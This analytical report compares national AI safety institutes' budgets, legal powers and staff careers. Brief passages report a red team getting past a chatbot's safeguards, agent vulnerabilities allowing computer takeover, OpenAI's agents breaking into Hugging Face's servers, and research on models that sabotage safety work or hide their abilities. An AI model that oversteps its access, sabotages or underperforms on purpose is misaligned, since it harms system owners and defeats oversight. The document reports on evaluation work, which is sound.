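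| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Part of a government department | | | Still "AI Safety Institute" in May 2026 |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission decision; AI Act | | | |

The EU AI Office differs from the other seven bodies because it belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. This work requires lawyers and investigators as well as testers, so the office's size would be a poor guide to what a testing institute needs.

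Counts of such institutes vary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like Britain's. *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for Canada's AI minister from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also lists ten members of the international network, but they include Britain and the EU. Australia became a founding member of the network a year before it announced an institute, so membership is weak evidence that a country had its own testing team.

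By February 2026 the network had also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Like the UK and US institutes, it dropped the word "safety", although Canada's and Australia's institutes kept it.

### How Canada's institute works

Canada's institute is small and does much of its work through other organisations. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) gives the institute's initial budget as C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, which is less than the American centre's US$10 million because the Canadian dollar is worth less.

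An office in the innovation department leads policy and international work. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds research across many universities, manages grants for projects that researchers propose. It announced ten such projects in June 2025 and two longer collaborations that November. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses. The institute had started 13 of these by the time of the briefing, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

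Some of the Canadian grants pay for research on misinformation and on AI models' bias against dialects. Canada announced these projects in 2025, the same year that Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit, in February. Canada's institute also addresses more distant risks. In July 2025 it signed a $1 million partnership with the British institute to fund alignment research, and it still lists systems that may "hinder human oversight" among its concerns. One institute can evidently cover both kinds of risk, at least through grants, so Britain did not have to narrow its institute's remit.

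The current budget of Canada's AI safety institute is uncertain. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported more than C$200 million in commitments to the institute and the research centres Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute. Even a tenth of that, C$20 million, would equal two years of the institute's original budget.

### Is the American budget one-eighth of the British?

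In November 2026, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the American centre's $10 million a year as about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million that October, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the best-known British figure of £66 million is roughly $88 million, and the American budget is nearer one-ninth of it.

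The eight-to-one ratio most likely comes from using the 2026–27 budget. The £66 million was for 2025–26, but the plan for 2026–27 was £60 million before any addition, which is about $80 million, or eight times the American budget. An old exchange rate is a less likely explanation, because the pound would have to be worth only $1.21 for £66 million to give the same ratio. Rounding could also explain it.

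Both fractions may soon be out of date. If Britain spreads its additional £120 million over the three years from 2027–28, its institute will have £100 million ($134 million) a year. At its present budget, the American centre would have less than one-thirteenth of that, but it would have about one-fifth if Congress granted the $27 million the administration requested. These ratios exclude free computing and other help in kind.

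### Four explanations for the difference

Lack of a statute cannot by itself explain the American centre's troubles, because the British and Canadian institutes have no statute either. South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for an institute, but it took effect in January 2026, seven months after a new party came to power. A statute might still have helped the American centre, especially one that required it to publish its findings. The best test would be an institute with a statute under a government that disliked its work, but none of the eight clearly fits.

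Canada's institute started with less money than the American one, yet it kept its name and shared in new funding, so a small budget alone does not make an institute insecure. Budget size may still affect how much damage a dispute does, because losing three senior people hurts a team of a few dozen more than a team of 200. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since ministers give more money to institutes they already value.

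Changes of governing party have affected the institutes differently. Labour took over the British institute from the Conservatives and promised to expand it. In South Korea, the Democratic Party replaced the conservative government in June 2025, and the international network met in Seoul 13 months later, which suggests the country was still taking part. The American centre lost the word "safety" from its name after a change of party, but its worst leadership troubles came more than a year into the new presidency.

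The new government's attitude to its predecessor's AI policy may matter more than its party. This explanation would be circular if the only evidence of that attitude were how the government later treated the institute, but the parties had stated their positions before they took office. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the Biden order behind the American institute, while Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. An observer would have expected more trouble in Washington than in London based on those promises, but would not have predicted the administration's request in 2026 to more than double the centre's budget.

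The British and American institutes both depend on companies, so dependence cannot easily explain why they fared differently. The American centre signed new testing agreements in 2026, while its leadership was in disarray, but the British institute lost access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Access resumed after 17 days. About two weeks later HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million, even though dependence on companies had put the institute's work at risk.

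Eight cases, with budget figures for only three, are enough to rule out simple explanations but not to establish a cause. The American institute had no statute, a small budget and many new staff, and the president had revoked its founding order. The Commerce Department and the White House also disagreed over who should run it. One or more of these factors could have caused the damage, and no other institute in the table had the same combination.

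### Should Britain's institute have legal powers?

The loss of access in September came during a British debate about whether the institute needs statutory powers. Parliament could make the institute permanent, give it a right to test models before release, or let it block releases. Campaigners often propose these measures together, but Parliament could adopt any one of them without the others.

When asked in October 2025 about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, Lloyd did not commit the government to any. But a year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, following work with developers "and the US Government". The reference to the US suggests that the institute's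 access to unreleased models now depends partly on Washington.

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. In her account, the bill could cover a developer just because an energy company or data centre used its model. Both accounts could be accurate, since a clause with a narrow purpose can still give ministers wide powers. Smith described these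 powers as going to the government, so the institute could remain an adviser and carry out tests on ministers' behalf.

#### The case for powers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee of MPs valued what the institute had achieved through voluntary cooperation, but pointed out that cooperation cannot guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The last is probably the most serious. Voluntary access lets companies invite testers when they expect good results and stop inviting them when they have something to hide.

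The 17-day interruption in September supports the committee's argument about access. Trump's June order seeks 30 days of early access for the American government. In a period that short, a 17-day delay could use up most of the time available for testing a model and fixing its faults.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, proposes going further by turning the institute into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards. This would also make the institute more permanent, but a short Act could do that without giving it enforcement powers. The Act could establish the institute and its duty to publish research, and leave regulation to another body.

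#### The case against

The main risk is that companies would become less open. The institute now has voluntary projects with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. Engineers have good reason to explain a weakness to someone who will help them fix it. If the same person could fine their employer or delay a product, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer. Even with a legal right to test a model, the institute could not easily get candid answers from the people who built it.

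This objection is much stronger against a regulator than against a right of access. Parliament could give a separate body the power to compel testing and keep the institute's researchers out of enforcement. Companies would still know that the findings might reach the regulator, so some loss of trust seems likely. The government could limit that loss with clear rules about which findings the institute must pass on.

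Jurisdiction is a harder problem because most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged are beyond Britain's legal reach. If the US government asked an American company to withhold a model and British law required the company to share it, the company would probably obey its own government. Britain's main leverage would be to restrict sales of the model in the UK, which would also hurt British customers.

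Smith fears that regulation is already harming customers by delaying releases. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU's stricter rules may explain the difference. But Britain had no law on frontier AI, so other rules or ordinary commercial decisions must explain much of the delay there.

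Timing is a further objection. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but notes that safety standards and the science behind them are still immature. One option it describes is to give ministers interim powers and leave the regulator to a later bill. That would let Parliament secure access before experts agree on what counts as a safe model, but ministers' powers would be less protected from political pressure than an independent regulator's.

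Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, with Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, as a common standard. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing organisations, could then certify the firms. They also want the institute to lead research on ways to verify companies' claims about their AI systems. Much of this work could continue if a developer stopped cooperating, but it would not tell ministers whether a particular unreleased model was dangerous, the information they stood to lose in September.

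## Evidence on careers in evaluation

Researchers who join a government testing institute may be committing several years of their careers to a body that the government can rename, move or defund within months. The evidence on how they have fared is limited to a few public biographies, the institutes' job adverts, and the opinions of current and former staff, most of whom liked the work.

### Where former staff went

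The table gives later posts for seven people who worked at the institutes.

| Person | Work at the institute | Later post | Type of employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | UK, control and safety cases | OpenAI, until October 2026 | AI company |
| Ollie Matthews | UK, control team | OpenAI's alignment team | AI company |
| Paul Christiano | US, head of AI safety, later senior adviser | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, while still an adviser | Foundation that controls an AI company |
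| Geoffrey Irving | UK, chief scientist | Starting an alignment research organisation | Nonprofit |
| Peter Wallich | UK, senior adviser on AI risk | Constellation Institute | Nonprofit |
| Yarin Gal | UK, research director | Oxford, where he had kept his post | University |
| Jade Leung | UK, chief technology officer | Security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce | Other government post |

Three of the seven joined OpenAI or the foundation that controls it, two went to nonprofits, one to a university and one to another government post. Leung also stayed on as the institute's vice-chair.

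The table covers only seven people, while the British institute alone has about 200 staff, and these seven are the easiest to find. Korbak and Matthews are included because MATS, a programme in which experienced AI safety researchers mentor newcomers, publishes their biographies. Someone who left the field after being dismissed would be much harder to trace. The table lists no later job for Elizabeth Kelly, Chris Fall or Collin Burns, so it cannot support any general claim about the American institute.

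None of the biographies or announcements gives political instability as a reason for leaving. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (about spring 2026) that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute, which he called his favourite job to date. The AI Security Institute still quotes him and Gal on its careers page, as its former chief scientist and former research director. But people rarely criticise an employer they hope to work with again, so their silence about politics is weak evidence that it played no part.

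Staff moves between employers are better evidence that the skills transfer. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining the institute, according to his MATS page. In London he studied control and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He then moved to OpenAI, where he monitored AI agents for misalignment. Matthews also moved to OpenAI with experience in control research.

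### Vacancies in 2025 and 2026

The American centre advertised for staff in early 2026 but had stopped by the autumn. It advertised at least five jobs under the name CAISI, which dates them to between June 2025 and September 2026. NIST wanted one recruit to test biological AI models for dangers to national security. It also sought a social scientist on the partnerships team to manage relations with frontier laboratories. NIST said the frontier assessment job involved inventing new tests and tracking strategic competition and the spread of AI.

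NIST advertised its *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* post (2026) from 3 February to 3 March, with a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The top of that range is close to the British institute's £145,000. In March, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that the centre was looking for AI experts as it expanded its work.

By 30 September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The new fiscal year began the next day without a settled budget, and the centre had only an acting head. Either could explain the halt, as could a decision that the teams were large enough.

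The adverts also show how insecure a new post can be. NIST told applicants to the agent security team that they might have to serve a one-year trial period. Their employment would then end unless an official certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. NIST could consider its own needs as well as the person's work, so a good researcher could lose the job because priorities had changed. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition.

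Britain's AI Security Institute continued to recruit alignment researchers after it dropped "safety" from its name. It advertised for a manager for a new alignment team that included complexity theorists, with a deadline of 15 June 2025, four months after the renaming. In October 2026, two of the vacancies on its job board were for alignment work.

The careers page listed no technical vacancies in late November, only a post for a workplace technology engineer. The institute may have filled the October vacancies, closed them or listed them elsewhere. The government had announced the extra £120 million only a month earlier, so it was too soon to expect new jobs from it.

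Counting these adverts would probably exaggerate the government's share of AI safety jobs, because civil service rules normally require public adverts, while companies and nonprofits can recruit through their contacts. The two institutes together probably have around 150 technical staff, but calculating their share would also require a count of safety staff at companies, nonprofits and universities. That count would depend on whether companies' security engineers were included.

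Wallich said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that for every person trying to prevent catastrophic AI risk, "many more" were working to advance frontier capabilities. He also said that public bodies' safety staff were not growing as fast as private AI development, but he gave no numbers for either claim.

### Risks to a government evaluator

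Government evaluators face at least five career risks, and the two countries' records on them are very different.

| Risk | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal during probation | No known case | Planned for up to 500 NIST staff in 2025; the number dismissed from the institute is unclear |
| A changed remit | Bias dropped in February 2025 | More emphasis on "demonstrable" risks and competition from June 2025 |
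| Loss of permission to publish | No general halt, but sensitive results stay private | Reported pause in June 2026, apparently affecting mainly reports on American models |
| A politically unwelcome former employer | No known case | Burns lost the director's post in April 2026 |
| Rules on outside interests and later jobs | They apply, but two former staff joined OpenAI | Christiano may not take part in model evaluations |

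A change of remit does not necessarily lead to job losses, and its effect on researchers depends on their subject. In Britain, work on alignment grew while bias disappeared from the list of priorities. In February 2026 the UK government announced that OpenAI would add £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project. The funding is reassuring for alignment researchers, although it comes from a company whose models the institute tests.

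Losing permission to publish can do more lasting damage. Other employers judge evaluators' ability by their reports, and a secret result is of little use in a job application. Britain's AI Security Institute also keeps a lot of its research private, but its researchers can still build a public record. In April 2026, for example, it published an update on testing whether AI models would sabotage safety research.

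The risk that a former employer will count against a researcher is so far specific to the US. Unlike a financial conflict, researchers can't remove it by selling shares. Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before the Trump administration dropped its plan to appoint him. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department official saying only that the department had decided "to move in a different direction". Other reports attributed the decision to his time at Anthropic.

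In Britain, experience at an AI company has been an advantage, though avoiding conflicts of interest can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The Star reported in 2026 that the company could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At that valuation, a holding worth £10,000 in early 2023 would be worth more than £2 million, before allowing for any new shares issued.

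Rules on later employment did not stop Korbak or Matthews from joining OpenAI, though they may have delayed the moves or restricted the work. Christiano's case is more unusual because he took a second role without leaving the government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation's more exact account, he is a full member of the foundation's board and a non-voting observer on the company's.

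In his government job, Christiano will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. This deals with the conflict of interest fairly well, but it means the US institute can no longer use him to design and run tests of frontier models, the work it originally hired him to do.

### The case for joining

People who recommend government work usually emphasise its access and influence. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving urged other technical people to join him because coordination on AI was important and had too few resources. Leung told TIME that leaving OpenAI had been worth it for the chance to shape how AI is governed, and that a public interest body outside the companies should make the decisions. The institute was still new, and both were relying largely on what it could become.

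In his first few days at the institute, Irving helped get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, promises that AI companies made around the 2024 summit. By 2026, he wrote, the institute's findings on Anthropic's Mythos had reached governments in Britain and elsewhere, and its staff had gained more freedom from ordinary government procedures because of their good results. He thought there were few better places for someone early in their career to combine public service with advanced safety research.

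Xander Davies, an American, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard, and was leading its red team at 25. The team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It shares such findings with the companies so they can strengthen their systems.

The American centre has also had this kind of influence. OpenAI reported that the centre's staff had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites.

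This argument is stronger on influence than on access, because company researchers generally have better access to the models. The British institute's staff see models before release but are not told how the companies train them. Irving acknowledged that some research is easier inside a company, including work that needs very large training runs or a full view of a leading model's internal workings. He was also trying to recruit his own successor, which gave him a reason to emphasise the job's attractions.

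### The case for staying away

Few former insiders publicly advise people to avoid government altogether, but one could easily argue for doing so from the American record. An evaluator in the US government could lose the job because of their start date, or finish a careful test that officials then decide not to publish. An independent nonprofit may be a better place for someone who wants to tell the public which systems are dangerous.

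In late August 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, released a detailed report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, while the American centre's public reports on models were reportedly on hold. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate, so METR was not fully independent of the company.

Wallich complained more about bureaucracy than politics. He said that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff, and that slow security clearance can keep experts new to Britain out of classified discussions. Even well-meant practices, such as hiding applicants' names, can make specialist talent harder to recognise. He still thought the institute had shown that a mission could attract strong technical people.

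The argument is much weaker for Britain. The institute's technical team was far larger six months after the renaming than in spring 2024, and the government increased its funding in 2026. A researcher who stayed away in 2025 because they feared the institute would soon close would have been wrong, though this growth doesn't guarantee anyone's job.

Working for a private employer can also be risky. In October, Chan (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

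Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI did not specify what information the researchers had allegedly mishandled, so it is hard to judge who was right. Either way, a former government evaluator lost a company job in a dispute about dealing with outside evaluators.

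Three dismissals are too few to show that company jobs are less secure than government ones, but they show that researchers cannot rely on leaving government to escape an employer's control over what they can share. A company can also offer several times the government salary, which makes it easier to save enough to live on after a dismissal.

### The case for a temporary stay

A compromise is to join for a few years while keeping skills and contacts useful elsewhere. Some of the British staff who turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages describe their time in government as a "tour of duty". The advertised American posts are limited to four years, even for recruits who want to stay longer.

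The British careers in the table fit this advice fairly well. Irving and Wallich found or created jobs in nonprofits, Korbak and Matthews joined a leading company, and Gal kept his university post. Their success may also reflect how well qualified they already were.

Irving also changed his mind about how government work affects a research career. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice. He later called that "a bad take", because companies pursue a fairly narrow set of safety strategies and independent organisations can try others. He thought the institute's work was sometimes valuable because it was done in government, and sometimes because the institute was an independent group of talented researchers. The second kind of work is easier to continue after leaving the institute.

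A temporary stay is riskier for an American evaluator whose reports remain secret. The centre has continued to publish guidance on evaluation methods, so a researcher could protect their career prospects by working on some of that guidance alongside private testing. For Britain, the evidence favours a temporary stay over avoiding government or counting on a long career there, because a temporary stay lets people use the institute's influence without depending on the next spending review.

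### A choice in February 2025

A hypothetical American researcher who studies whether AI models deceive their users has offers from both the American centre and the British institute in the last week of February 2025. She can accept either offer because she meets the American centre's citizenship requirement and the British institute can sponsor her visa.

The American offer looked risky. President Trump had revoked the order behind the institute, its director was leaving, and the press expected NIST to dismiss hundreds of its newest staff. Meyer also gave her a reason for hope. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senators that he wanted a "light-touch" approach based on standards and would try to lead it himself. That suggested NIST's AI work would continue, though someone hired that month might still lose their job.

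There was uncertainty in London too, where the institute had just changed its name. In his Munich speech and his letter to MPs of 24 February, Peter Kyle kept AI getting out of control among the institute's concerns, and Labour had promised to expand the institute. But Fortune (2025) asked Hogarth why the institute no longer focused on that risk, and a researcher working on it who read only the press might have concluded that Britain had abandoned the subject.

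Suppose she valued a year at the American institute 50% more than a year in London, because she would be closer to home and to the leading companies. If *p* is the chance of losing the American job almost immediately, that job has an expected value of 1.5 × (1 − *p*), compared with 1 for London. The American job was therefore the better choice only if *p* was below one-third. Most of the institute's staff were on probation and dismissals seemed imminent, so she could easily have put the risk higher than that, and London was the sensible choice.

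Jobs at the American institute turned out to be safer than they looked. A rough estimate of 24 dismissals is probably much too high, and even that would have been 30% of the posts in NIST's AI programme. New recruits would have faced a higher risk than established staff, but they might well have kept their jobs.

She would probably still have been happier in London. The British institute later published many more posts on alignment and loss of control, including work on models that hide their abilities. In Washington she would have worked under several leaders in turn in 2026, and might have been unable to publish tests of American models from that June. London would have had some frustrations too, including the abolition of the institute's department and 17 days without access to new models. London was the better choice because of the freedom to publish, although fear of dismissal was a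 good reason to choose it in February 2025.

Someone with different aims could reasonably have chosen Washington. The centre there made comparing Chinese and American models one of its main public tasks, which would have suited a specialist in that work. A researcher on bias would have had good reason to refuse both offers, since Britain had just dropped the subject and the new American administration was hostile to much of it. A university, or one of the projects that Canada's institute began funding that June, would have been a safer choice.
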